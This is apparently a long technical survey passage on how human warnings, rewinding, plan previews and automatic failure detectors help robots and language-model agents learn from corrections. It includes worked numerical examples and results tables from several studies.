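Suppose lifting a mug makes the supervisor nervous. They press the warn button during 30% of successful lifts and 90% of failed ones, and each press gives the robot a penalty of 1. If nine lifts in ten succeed, the average penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.36 per lift. Improving the success rate to 99% lowers the average only to about 0.31, while a robot that never lifts the mug receives no penalty.

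Ignoring warnings that the supervisor later cancels would remove much of this distortion. If the supervisor cancels every press in a successful run, the average penalty is 0.09 at the lower success rate and 0.009 at the higher one, so the robot gains much more from improving. But it still receives no penalty if it leaves the mug on the table, so it needs a reason to lift, such as a reward of 1 for every mug that reaches the shelf. With that reward, lifting would be better than leaving the mug, even if every press still counted.

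A prior policy could also provide that reason, but only if its influence were strong enough. In the lander tests, the craft could find a way to land that drew no stops, whereas in the mug example every way of lifting draws some presses. Suppose the prior lifts the mug 99% of the time and lifting is a single decision. RIFT's objective would then make the robot lift in most runs only if ω were above about 0.08, or above about 0.02 if cancelled presses carried no penalty. Most of the lander experiments used 0.001. The values aren't directly comparable, because the right setting depends on how the prior spreads its probability over actions, but a setting that works for stops could be far too low for warnings.

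## Can rewinding the robot make up for a late correction?

Some systems allow for the supervisor's late reaction by moving the robot back before the correction starts. The supervisor of the robot that veered towards a tree would still react only once the robot was beside the trunk, but could then rewind it to the path and show it how to stay there.

A robot is also more likely to succeed from an earlier position. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,000 simulated situations in which a robot had gone wrong but could still finish its task. On one test platform, a policy that succeeded in 98.8% of runs from the normal start succeeded in 48.0% from these situations. On the other, policies recovered from situations they had got into themselves 15% to 20% of the time, while other policies recovered from the same situations 58% to 70% of the time. Part of this gap arises because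 the situations came from runs that the original policy had failed. Even so, a policy that has got itself stuck often seems to need help.

### Three seconds back, then a correction

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Genie Centurion*, describe a rewind system for a two-armed robot, which the operator controls with a pair of virtual-reality controllers:

1. The operator presses the Y button to start the policy.
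2. While the policy runs, the robot stores its own positions from the past three seconds.
3. If the policy fails, the operator presses X. The system sends the stored positions to the robot in reverse order, so the arms retrace their path.
4. The operator can move the objects around, to vary the situation.
5. The operator presses a side button and steers the robot through the correction.
6. The system labels the stretch that the operator steered and adds it to the data for the next round of training.

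The policy trains only on the stretches that people steered. It had already learned from over a million recordings of other tasks, so it seldom failed while reaching for something, and most of its failures came at the last moment of a grasp or insertion.

The researchers compared this with two other ways of collecting data. In one, people steered the robot through the whole task. In the other, a second person also disturbed the scene during the demonstration, for example by turning an object. Each score below is the share of a task's steps that the robot completed, averaged over 50 trials.

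| Task | Full demonstrations | Demonstrations with disturbances | Genie Centurion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a sandwich | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Inserting a connector | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Heating food in a microwave | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Typing | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Within each task, the methods had the same number of recordings. Genie Centurion also matched the performance of full demonstrations with 44.5% as many video frames, on average. But the researchers kept adding rounds until its score passed 0.9, which slightly inflates its final scores. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewinding, because Genie Centurion concentrated on the policy's own failures, as corrections without rewinding also do.

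Wang and colleagues tested rewinding separately on the sandwich task. Starting from a policy that succeeded 20% of the time, training on corrections without rewinding raised the score to 0.69, while training with rewinding raised it to only 0.50. Starting from 80%, rewinding did better, with 0.91 against 0.84. They think a weak policy benefits more from examples of getting out of trouble, and a strong one from examples of the step done properly the first time. Four scores from one task are only weak evidence for this. In the typing task, they increased the share of rewinds only in the last round, when the score had already reached 0.85.

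### Steering back by hand

Automatic rewinding may help a weak policy less because software drives the robot out of trouble, and the policy never trains on that recovery. In *RaC*, the operator steers the robot back by hand, and the return becomes training data along with the correction. A heat map over the camera image shows where the grippers spent the most time in the original demonstrations, so the operator can see which positions are familiar to the policy. The run ends once the operator has corrected the failed step.

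The robot can then learn to back up and try again by itself. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 50%, three attempts give 87.5%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed one leaves the objects usable.

A policy trained this way hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of trials after five hours of data. An earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of data, though the robots and set-ups differed. *RaC* also did better than HG-DAgger-style training. The operators in *RaC* had instructions to step in as soon as the robot began to go off course, so the results don't show how well the method works when people are late. It should tolerate some delay, because the operator can return the robot to any familiar position and doesn't have to know when the error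 began.

### How far should the robot go back?

A three-second rewind reaches the mistake only if the supervisor reacts within three seconds of it. In the mug example, the gripper closes on the rim at 4.0 seconds. If the supervisor asks for a rewind at 6.5 seconds, the arm can go back to 3.5, just before the bad grip, but at 7.5 it can only go back to 4.5, when the gripper was already on the rim. Three seconds would usually have been too short in Stiber and colleagues' assembly task, where spoken reports came 11.2 seconds after the error on average.

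*ARMADA* describes a system that calculates the distance instead. Its failure detector, FLOAT, compares the run so far with each of the original demonstrations. It uses optimal transport, a method that finds the cheapest way to match the moments of one recording to those of another, where matching two moments costs more the less alike they look to the policy. The FLOAT index, λ, is the cost of matching the run to the closest demonstration. FLOAT raises an alarm when λ exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. The robot then returns to the latest step t at which

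λ_t ≤ 0.2 λ_now.

If the index is 0.50 at the alarm, the robot goes back to the last moment when the index was 0.10 or lower. A person puts the objects back in place and then demonstrates the correction. One operator can serve several robots because each robot joins a queue when it needs help.

The researchers tried this on four tasks with a physical robot arm: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Nearly 95% of the time, FLOAT was right about whether a run would fail. Over three rounds of evaluation, with retraining between rounds, the success rate improved by 25.9% on average, more than four times the improvement with Sirius, which has no rewinding.

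The paper doesn't specify whether the 25.9% gain is in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. A starting rate of 40% would rise to 65.9% in the first case and 50.4% in the second. Percentage points are more likely, because the paper describes a 23.3% fall in human intervention as absolute. Sirius would then have gained less than 6.5 points. The abstract's "more than 4× increase in success rate" compares the two improvements, so the success rate itself didn't necessarily quadruple.

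The comparison with Sirius doesn't isolate rewinding either, because Sirius also weights its training data differently. A revised version of the paper compares the system with and without rewinding, but shows the results only in a chart, without giving numbers in the text. The pattern across tasks fits the idea that rewinding matters. ARMADA improved most at hanging the mug and folding the towel, where mistakes often leave the robot in a state it can't recover from, and Sirius hardly improved on those tasks. In the first round, rewinding also meant more work for the operator.

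*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how much it matters where the robot rewinds to. In this system, the robot goes back and the same policy tries again, without anyone demonstrating a correction. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video, picks out safe moments in the demonstrations to use as checkpoints, such as just after a grasp closes. During a run, software tracks which checkpoints the robot has passed and flags a possible failure when the policy's plan for the next few moments suddenly differs from the plan it made one step earlier.

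They ran six tasks on a physical two-armed robot, with 20 runs of each task in each condition. In half the conditions, a person interfered until part of the task failed, for instance by reopening a drawer the robot had closed.

| What the robot does after an alarm | Success without interference | Success with interference |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Goes back until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |
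| Goes back to a checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |

Rewinding the robot until the alarm cleared was hardly better than doing nothing, because the robot stopped at a point that still led to the failure. Using a weaker failure detector with the same checkpoints lowered the success rate with interference to 67.5%, so where the robot rewound to mattered more than which detector it used.

### Letting the operator choose

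In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *FlowPRO* (2026), the operator decides how far to rewind the robot after a mistake, taking it back to just before the mistake began. A headset shows the camera image from that moment so the operator can put the objects back where they were and then demonstrate the correct movement.

This gives the robot two recordings from the same starting point, one bad and one good. It also helps with the problem of deciding which steps before a takeover were bad, since the operator has marked where the bad stretch begins. For each position in that stretch, software draws a smooth path from the arm's position to the person's correction. The policy then trains to prefer that path to what it did, by minimising

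−ln σ(r(good) − r(bad)).

Here r measures how much closer the new policy comes to producing a movement than the previous round's policy did, and σ turns the difference between r for the good movement and r for the bad one into a probability. If r is 0 for both, the penalty is 0.69. If r is 1 for the good movement and −1 for the bad one, the penalty falls to 0.13. Another term keeps both r values close to zero, because the policy could otherwise lower the penalty while getting further from producing either movement.

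FlowPRO had the highest success rate on four two-armed tasks, including capping a pen and plugging in a USB connector. But the competing methods used the same procedure for collecting data, so the result is stronger evidence for FlowPRO's training method than for rewinding.

### What rewinding can't undo

A simulator can restore a whole scene, but a physical robot can return only its own joints to an earlier position. *RoboRecover* recreates a moment by resetting the simulation and replaying the robot's actions. Li and colleagues rejected any case in which an object ended up 2 millimetres or more from where it had been.

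| State of the mug | What rewinding achieves | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, with the gripper lined up wrongly | The arm can try again | Nothing |
| Lying on its side on the table | The arm is ready for another attempt | Someone has to stand the mug up |
| Broken on the floor | The arm is ready for another attempt | Someone has to clean up and fetch another mug |

ARMADA's rewinding is partly meant for the second kind of failure. If the robot knocks over the cup of marbles, the arm goes back while a person gathers up the marbles. A person isn't always needed when something has moved, though. In the *Rewind-IL* tests, a robot whose drawer had come open could return to an earlier checkpoint and close the drawer again. But the system doesn't check that the objects are in a suitable place before it resumes. Zheng and colleagues leave that check for future work.

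Only earlier action could have saved the broken mug. Even a rewind that starts before the fall may be too slow. If the arm starts retracing its path at 6.5 seconds and moves at its original speed, it needs 2.5 seconds to return to where it gripped the mug, but the mug falls after half a second.

How much a late correction matters depends on why the robot is running. In a laboratory with a box of cheap mugs, the supervisor can replace a broken one, rewind the arm and record a good correction, losing only a mug and some time. If the robot is putting away someone's own dishes, that person has lost a mug even if the robot learns from the mistake. A warn button therefore has the greatest advantage over rewinding when objects are valuable or hard to replace, or when resetting the scene takes a long time.

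### Using a warning to choose the starting point

A warn button could also help with rewinding by marking roughly when the trouble began. Suppose the arm is carrying a sponge instead of a mug. It grips the sponge by a corner at 4 seconds, and the supervisor presses the warn button at 5.3 seconds. Because the sponge won't break, the supervisor waits and takes over only at 15 seconds. A three-second rewind would take the arm back to 12 seconds, long after the bad grip. The warning still marks 5.3 seconds however long the supervisor waits, provided the system has kept a long enough record.

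The system could subtract the supervisor's reaction time from the time of the press, then return the robot to the last checkpoint before that point. Without this allowance, it might choose a checkpoint just after the grasp closed, when the robot already has the bad grip. The robot shouldn't return only to the moment of the press, because the gripper is already holding the corner by then, and it would probably do as badly as the robots in *Rewind-IL* that went back only until the alarm cleared.

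None of these rewind systems uses an earlier human warning, and nobody appears to have tested the combination. *FlowPRO* comes closest, but its operator chooses the starting point after seeing the mistake. Choosing afterwards may work better than a warning when the operator remembers what happened, since hindsight can reveal an error that nobody noticed at the time. A warning would probably add more when the trouble began long before the takeover, or when software decides how far to rewind. For example, if ARMADA chose to rewind to a moment after the supervisor had pressed the warn button, the system could use the warning to go back further.

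## Could a display or an automatic alarm give the warning sooner?

A supervisor can't press a warn button before noticing that something is wrong. When a robot picks up a mug by the rim, for example, the mug starts to slip only after the gripper has closed. A display could show the supervisor what the robot is about to do, or software could monitor the robot and raise an alarm automatically. Researchers have tested both, but few of the tests measured how many seconds a supervisor would gain.

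### Seeing the planned movement

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* describes a system called PHIL, which shows the operator the robot's plan in a headset. The policy plans 30 movements at a time, enough for 1.5 seconds. The robot makes the first ten, and then the policy plans again from the latest camera images. The headset draws each plan over the real table as two coloured trails, one for each tip of the gripper. The gap between the trails shows whether the gripper will be open or closed.

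If the trails lead somewhere wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and steers. The policy still makes a new plan every half second and the headset shows each one, so the operator can let go once the latest plan looks right.

In the mug example, the gripper closes on the rim at 4.0 seconds and the supervisor presses the warn button at 5.3. The trails could show the gripper closing there from 2.5 seconds, but the supervisor would have at most 1.5 seconds to see that they end at the rim and to act on it, and the next plan might be different anyway. After the bad grip, the preview would be less useful because it shows only where the gripper will go, so the trails could lead smoothly to the shelf while the mug slipped.

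PHIL also uses the plans the operator overrode as examples of what not to do. It pairs each plan with the next 30 movements the robot actually made from the same position. It then trains the policy to prefer those movements to the plan, while continuing to train it on the original demonstrations. This resembles FlowPRO's preference training, but PHIL compares how closely the current policy reproduces each sequence, rather than how much closer it has come since the previous round. PHIL doesn't treat the last plan the operator saw before letting go as a bad example, since letting go implies that the plan was acceptable.

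The researchers tested PHIL on four tasks with a physical arm, such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. With five runs of corrections per condition, one type of policy succeeded 70.3% of the time on average with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. A larger, pretrained policy reached 76.9% with PHIL and 57.8% with HG-DAgger. But PHIL's operators had the preview and HG-DAgger's did not, so these comparisons mix the effect of the preview with that of the training method.

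A further test, using policies that had started with very few demonstrations, showed a difference between the two. These are the average success rates over the four tasks, from 100 trials each.

| What the operator watched | Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) | Preference training (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot only | 37% | 31% |
| The preview as well | 40% | 54% |
| The preview in two of the five runs | 52% | 12% |

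When the robot copied the corrections, the preview added only three successes per hundred attempts, and towel folding got worse. The preview helped much more with preference training. Mixing both kinds of correction worked nearly as well as PHIL when the robot copied them, but badly with preference training. Each condition used only five correction runs, so a few unusual ones could have affected the results.

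The preview had a clearer effect on needless retries. Robots trained on ordinary corrections backed up and tried again when nothing was wrong 214 times in 120 successful runs, while robots trained on corrections made with the preview did so 21 times. This fits the earlier evidence that late corrections consist largely of getting the robot out of trouble. But the study reports no intervention times, so it doesn't show how much sooner the preview led anyone to act.

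### Showing where the robot is looking

In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) tested a display that needs no headset. Their two-armed robot has a screen for a face. It turns its head and animated eyes towards whatever it plans to handle next, and each pupil shows a mirror image of that object or place.

The 33 participants asked the robot to put a can or a bottle on a red or a white plate, and said "stop" if they saw it making a mistake. The researchers had set the robot up to pick the wrong object in a third of the trials and the wrong plate in another third. Each participant used the robot both with mirror eyes and with plain ones, and nobody explained the eyes to them.

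| Robot's mistake | Time to "stop", plain eyes | Time to "stop", mirror eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.52 ± 2.77 s | 4.66 ± 1.85 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.76 ± 1.31 s | 14.58 ± 2.90 s |

The times run from the start of the robot's action, so they are not intervention delays, but the columns can still be compared. With the mirror eyes, people stopped the robot 0.86 seconds sooner on average when it chose the wrong object, and 1.18 seconds sooner when it chose the wrong plate. The ± figures are standard deviations, and most are larger than these differences.

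The eyes had a significant effect in an analysis of variance (F(1,124) = 6.13, p < 0.05). The analysis covered both mistakes together, so it doesn't test the 0.86 seconds by itself, though there was no sign that the benefit depended on the mistake. Judging by the 124 degrees of freedom, the analysis appears to have treated every stop as coming from a different person, when most people had stopped the robot four times, so the p-value is only a rough guide.

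With mirror eyes, the robot looked at the wrong plate long before its arm moved there. At least one participant stopped the robot in response to this glance, after 4.29 seconds, while the earliest stop with plain eyes came after 14.09 seconds. Most of the others seemed to notice the glance but waited for the arm's movement to confirm it. Krüger and colleagues note that a robot may look at something for several reasons, and they expect people to act sooner with practice.

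This hesitation is a good argument for a warn button. The participants' only signal was "stop", which made the robot put down what it was holding and halt. With a warn button, they could have signalled their doubt when they saw the glance and still waited for the arm to move before stopping the robot. For the wrong plate, some of those warnings might have come about ten seconds before the stop. However, the study didn't measure when people first noticed the glance. The robot also made a mistake in two trials out of three, and someone who supervises a more reliable robot may pay less attention to its eyes.

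### When software asks for help

Displays don't help a supervisor who has looked away, but a robot-gated system can call them back.

ThriftyDAgger, a method from 2021, calls the supervisor when the situation is novel or risky. To measure novelty, it trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and checks how much they disagree. To measure risk, another network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state. An unfamiliar tablecloth is novel but probably harmless, while threading a needle may be risky even after plenty of practice because the robot still fails often.

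The supervisor also sets a budget, such as 10% of the robot's steps. The software then sets each threshold so that only the highest 10% of scores from earlier runs exceed it. In a 30-second task with 600 decisions, each measure should trigger about 60 calls for help, or 120 in total if the two never coincided. The budget limits the supervisor's workload, but more or fewer steps may need help. The runtime monitor that researchers later added to Sirius was better at choosing when to call.

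FIPER (2025) also looks for novelty, but combines it with uncertainty about the robot's next movements. To measure novelty, it uses what the policy senses during successful runs to train one network to imitate another, whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is worse in unfamiliar situations, so a large error suggests novelty. To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the policy produce many plans for the same moment and calculates how much they vary. The alarm goes off only if both measures are high over a short period, so an unfamiliar tablecloth shouldn't trigger it if the plans still agree.

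FIPER sets its thresholds from successful runs, using a technique called conformal prediction. In a simple version of the technique, we record the highest score in each of n successful runs. If we want false alarms in at most a fraction α of future successful runs, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 successful runs and α at 10%, k is 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. The highest score in a new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and only the top two exceed the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. With 19 runs, no threshold can guarantee a rate below 5%.

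This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. It also covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

### Predicting a failure before it begins

Newer detectors try to raise the alarm before anything has visibly gone wrong. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does this by assessing the robot's plan as well as the current scene. One network scores how much the camera images resemble a failing run. A second network takes the movements the policy has just proposed and predicts how the scene will look to the first network after one to ten of them, depending on the policy, and the first network scores that prediction too. ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold, whereas FIPER does so only if both of its measures are high.

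To find out how early the alarms came, Liu and colleagues had an AI model examine images from failed simulated runs and mark roughly when each failure began. They tested OpenVLA and π₀, two vision-language-action models (policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements). The table also includes Diff-DAgger, which uses only the uncertainty in the policy's actions.

| Policy | Detector | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm |
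|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8% of the run before the failure began |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 49% of the run after it began |
| π₀ | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 5% of the run before it began |
| π₀ | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 18% of the run after it began |
| π₀ | Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12% of the run before it began |

The false-alarm figures are derived from the paper's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Diff-DAgger gave the longest warning with π₀ only because it raised an alarm in nearly every run. FIPER's late alarms with OpenVLA may be partly due to the test, because OpenVLA normally produces a single action and the researchers had to adapt it to produce several.

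Each failed run lasted 535 steps, so ReAP's average lead was about 43 steps with OpenVLA and 24 with π₀. At 20 steps a second, a common rate for these simulated tasks, that is 2.2 and 1.2 seconds. These averages leave out the roughly one in five failures that ReAP missed, and some of the alarms may have come after the failure began.

ReAP also ran on a physical two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. Its balanced accuracy was 71% for the cloth, 90% for the plates and 80% for the cubes, where guessing would give 50%. The system only recorded its alarms and let the robot continue, so the researchers could test other detectors on the same runs. The tests therefore don't show whether a person could have used the alarms to prevent a failure.

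In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for signs of trouble inside the policy with a probe, a small neural network that takes as input the activity in one of the policy's middle layers. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure began, because the rest would mostly teach it to recognize failures that had already happened.

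The researchers count an alarm as early if it comes no later than the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a person would take over. An AI model marked these moments from video. In one set of simulated tests, they set the alarm threshold to allow 10% false alarms.

| Tasks | Failures caught early | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 53% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar | 35% | 16% |

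The probe missed or was late to catch nearly half of the failures on familiar tasks. It did worse on a physical arm, where it caught 48% of failures early on familiar tasks and 26% on unfamiliar ones, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA also fell on new tasks, from 77% to 68%.

An early alarm in these tests may have come just as the mistake became apparent. It would then save little more than the supervisor's reaction time.

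Podolinsky and colleagues' method can also set a threshold that guarantees both a minimum share of failures caught early and a maximum rate of false alarms. If the data can't support both guarantees, it gives no threshold. But the guarantees were weak. With false alarms limited to 15%, the highest share of failures it could guarantee to catch early in at least half of its 14 simulated tests was 15%. In those tests, the probe caught 39%. The guarantees also imply that at least 58% of alarms would be correct, but alarms raised at random would be correct about as often, because about 58% of the runs in this set failed.

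Unlike a press on a warn button, the probe's alarm comes with a guess about what is going wrong, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object. On the physical arm, its first guess was much better on familiar tasks than always naming the most common problem, but only 8% better on unfamiliar ones.

### An alarm outside the simulator

Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, found that an alarm can become less reliable outside the simulation it learned in. Their robot pushes and turns a thin wire and a catheter through the veins of the head, towards places where doctors could implant electrodes. They tested it in simulation and in 3D-printed veins under an X-ray camera, but not in patients.

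The failure detector estimated the chance that the attempt would fail within the next 20 control steps, or about 2.7 seconds. It learned entirely from simulated attempts in one set of veins and altered copies of it. In simulation, it detected 99.3% to 100% of failures, with false alarms in 0.8% to 6.7% of cases.

These high detection rates may partly reflect the time limit. An attempt ended if the wire hadn't reached its target in time, and one of the detector's inputs was how much of the attempt had passed. A detector could therefore predict many failures just from how little time was left.

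In the printed veins, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded. The estimated risk rose before the failures, but it also rose during some of the successful attempts. The researchers could try to correct this by setting a new threshold from these successful attempts. Even if they used all 14, the simple version of conformal prediction couldn't guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in 15.

Alarms can also be trained on physical robots. For ReAP's physical tests, Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each task on 40 to 200 runs of the same robot. This probably helped, but it means someone has to collect successful and failed runs before the alarm can work, whereas a person can give a warning in the first run.

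When the vein robot's estimated risk reaches 50%, a warning appears on the screen and the robot continues. If the risk stays above 80% for six steps in a row, the robot can pull the wire back for ten steps. Robertshaw and colleagues describe pulling the wire back as a proof of concept, not a tested safety feature. The on-screen warning is close to an automatic warn button, because it signals expected trouble without stopping the robot. It also seems safer while the risk estimates are unreliable, since a false warning doesn't interrupt a successful attempt.

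### What people and software can each see

The participants in *Mirror Eyes* had given the robot its instruction themselves, so they could recognise the wrong plate even when the robot placed the object neatly. ReAP's networks receive camera images and planned movements but not the instruction. If the correct plate is sometimes red and sometimes white, their input doesn't directly indicate which is right.

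Going for the wrong object accounted for 37% of failures in one of the simulated test sets that Podolinsky and colleagues used. Their probe has access to the instruction only as the policy represents it, so it might not detect the mistake if that representation is wrong.

Software can use information that people normally can't see, such as the policy's plan and internal activity. In one test of ReAP with OpenVLA, 17 of the 75 failures triggered an alarm based only on the predicted scene, not the current one. In some cases where the prediction triggered the alarm, nothing looked wrong at the time, so a person without a preview would have had no reason to press the button.

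| | Person with a warn button | Person with a display | Automatic alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it relies on | The visible scene and knowledge of the task | The same, plus the robot's plan or gaze | Camera images, plans or the policy's internal activity |
| What it is likely to miss | Errors that don't look wrong yet | Objects that don't behave as expected | Failures unlike those in its training |
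| Attention needed | Constant | Constant | Only after an alarm |

A person's attention also limits how many robots they can watch. Suppose a supervisor looks at each of n robots in turn for s seconds. If an error becomes visible at a random moment, the average wait before the supervisor looks at that robot is

(n − 1)²s / 2n.

If a supervisor looks at each robot in turn for two seconds, a problem goes unseen for an average of 0.5 seconds with two robots, 2.25 seconds with four and about 6 seconds with eight. The mug falls 3 seconds after the bad grip, so a supervisor with four robots would often be too late to save it, however easy the button was to press. A headset preview is even harder to use with several robots, because the operator has to follow a plan that changes twice a second.

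Alarms let one person look after more robots, but only if the alarms aren't too frequent. With OpenVLA, ReAP raised about 81 alarms in 150 runs, of which about 20 were false. If ten such robots each finished one run a minute, the supervisor would get an alarm every 11 seconds, or every 18 seconds with π₀. Most alarms would be correct, because both policies fail often, but the supervisor could hardly deal with one problem before the next arrived. At these failure rates, better policies would reduce the workload more than better alarms.

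Someone supervising a group of robots could use alarms and warn buttons together. The alarms would direct the supervisor to robots that seem to be in trouble, and the supervisor could press the warn button for the robot they were watching. The button would help when a robot misunderstood its instruction, which software may miss, as long as the supervisor happened to be looking.

### Could people's presses train or check the alarms?

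Failure detectors have already learned from takeovers, as in Sirius and *ValueFormer*, and presses could give them earlier examples of trouble.

The timing of the training labels can greatly affect how early an automatic alarm comes. Liu and colleagues trained part of ReAP in two ways. When they labelled every moment of a failed run as bad, the first alarm came 95% of the way through failed runs on average, counting missed failures as 100%. When they let the label rise steadily from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, the average fell to 45%. A steady rise is a crude guess about when trouble develops, so labels based on when a supervisor signalled trouble could plausibly do better, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

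AI models offer a cheap alternative to using button presses as labels. Podolinsky and colleagues paid about one cent per failed run to have a model mark when the failure began and what kind it was. The model can replay the video, knowing how the run ended. A supervisor may know things that the video doesn't show, such as an odd noise from the gripper, and can mark near misses in runs that succeeded. But a detector trained only on the moments when people pressed would learn to warn when a person would. To warn sooner, it would also need to learn from the seconds before the press.

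Developers could also use the presses to test an existing alarm. The system would record the alarms without showing them to the supervisor, who would press the button as usual. Comparing the two records would show which failures only the supervisor had warned of, which only the software had, and which neither had. If the supervisor could see the alarms, they might press only because they trusted the software.

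A robot that can receive both a person's warning and a detector's alarm could respond to either one or wait for both. In one test with OpenVLA, responding to either of ReAP's two scores caught 62 of 75 failures and gave false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs. Requiring both scores caught only 41 failures but reduced the false alarms to 6. A person and a detector might agree more or less often than ReAP's two networks did. Either signal would probably be enough reason to line up the hand controller, since a false alarm would then do little harm, but it might be better to wait for both before slowing the robot.

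## When would an earlier warning make things worse?

A false warning does little harm if the robot only lines up the hand controller and carries on. It can do more harm if someone takes over, because the robot might have recovered by itself. The person's correction may also be worse than what the robot would have done, as often happened in *Q-OIL*. Even a good correction takes time, because control has to pass to the person and then back to the robot.

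### How likely must a failure be?

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a rule for when intervening is worthwhile. It uses three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that a run will fail if left alone.
- *r* is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues.
- *d* is the share of good runs that the intervention spoils.

Intervening raises the success rate by pr, from the runs it rescues, and lowers it by (1 − p)d, from the runs it spoils. It therefore helps if

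pr > (1 − p)d.

Adding pd to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, so intervening helps only when

p > d/(r + d).

Suppose an intervention rescues 60% of failing runs and spoils 20% of good ones. Intervening in every run then raises the success rate only if more than 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2), or 25%, of runs would otherwise fail. The success rate rises by 20 percentage points if half the runs would fail, but falls by 12 points if only one in ten would.

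The rule counts a spoiled run and an unprevented failure as equally bad, and it leaves out the supervisor's time. It also shows why acting early can backfire. An early intervention is more likely to rescue a failing run, but the supervisor has less evidence that the run is failing.

Suppose 100 runs all begin to look slightly wrong, and 20 of them will really fail. A supervisor who takes over immediately in every run rescues 80% of the failing ones and spoils 20% of the others. That makes 16 rescued and 16 spoiled, so as many runs fail as if the supervisor had done nothing. Suppose the supervisor instead waits two seconds, by which time 70 of the 80 good runs clearly look fine, and takes over only in the other 30. Even if the delay cuts the rescue rate to 50%, the supervisor rescues 10 runs and spoils 2. Waiting loses its advantage if the rescue rate falls to 10%, as it might when a mug is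 already slipping.

### Warnings that made software agents fail

Vasudev and colleagues tested their rule on language-model agents, not robots. In these programs, a language model works through a task step by step, for example by searching for information and then answering a question. At each step, a smaller model, the critic, estimated whether the agent would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic would rate the one from the failing run as more likely to fail about 94% of the time.

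When the critic estimated a chance of failure above 60%, the software in some runs undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In other runs, it kept the action and added a message warning the agent that it would probably fail. Like a warn button, the message doesn't stop the agent. The table shows success rates without the critic and with the warning message.

| Agent | HotPotQA (questions needing several facts) | GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
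|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 51.3% | 18.9% → 8.9% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 67.3% | 34.4% → 23.3% | 14.7% → 15.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7% | 46.7% → 12.2% | 16.1% → 15.3% |

The message lowered every agent's success rate on HotPotQA and GAIA. Undoing the action did no better than leaving the agent alone on either benchmark, and it reduced MiniMax-M2.1's successes by about 40% on HotPotQA and roughly two-thirds on GAIA.

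The household tasks were different because the agents nearly always failed, so intervening had few successes to spoil. In a pilot with 50 of these tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued about 12% of its failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes, so it would help only if the failure rate was above 82%. The rule therefore predicted a small benefit, and Qwen-3-8B did improve in the full test. The researchers treat that gain as a sign of the effect's direction, not its exact size, because it was close to the smallest effect the test could detect.

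Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first or second step, when the agent would have succeeded immediately if left alone. When an intervention undid its first action, the agent often gave up a correct answer and started an unnecessary search, which set off further interventions. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 53% of HotPotQA questions when interventions were allowed only after the fifth step, compared with 51% at the critic's usual threshold and 57% with no interventions.

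More informative warnings didn't reliably help. When the message explained what seemed to be wrong, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without warnings, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Better predictions would also have helped little. The researchers estimated that success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points if the software had undone actions only in runs that were going to fail.

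### Does it help that the robot keeps moving?

A language-model agent reads the warning and may change what it does next, but a robot's policy normally has no input for a warn button, so a press needn't affect the robot's next movement. If the press doesn't affect the robot and nobody takes over, both r and d are zero. A press that doesn't stop the robot should therefore have a small d, but only until someone acts on it.

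We can test this on the 100 doubtful runs. Suppose the supervisor presses the warn button in every run, waits two seconds, and takes over only in the 30 that still look bad. Suppose also that being prepared raises the rescue rate from 50% to 60%. If the press also slows the robot, we assume the slowdown raises the rescue rate to 70% but spoils 4 of the 80 good runs, perhaps by making the robot spill what it is pouring.

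| What the supervisor does | Rescued | Spoiled | Net gain | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over immediately in all 100 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 20% |
| Waits, takes over in 30 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5% |
| Warns, waits, takes over in 30 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 4% |
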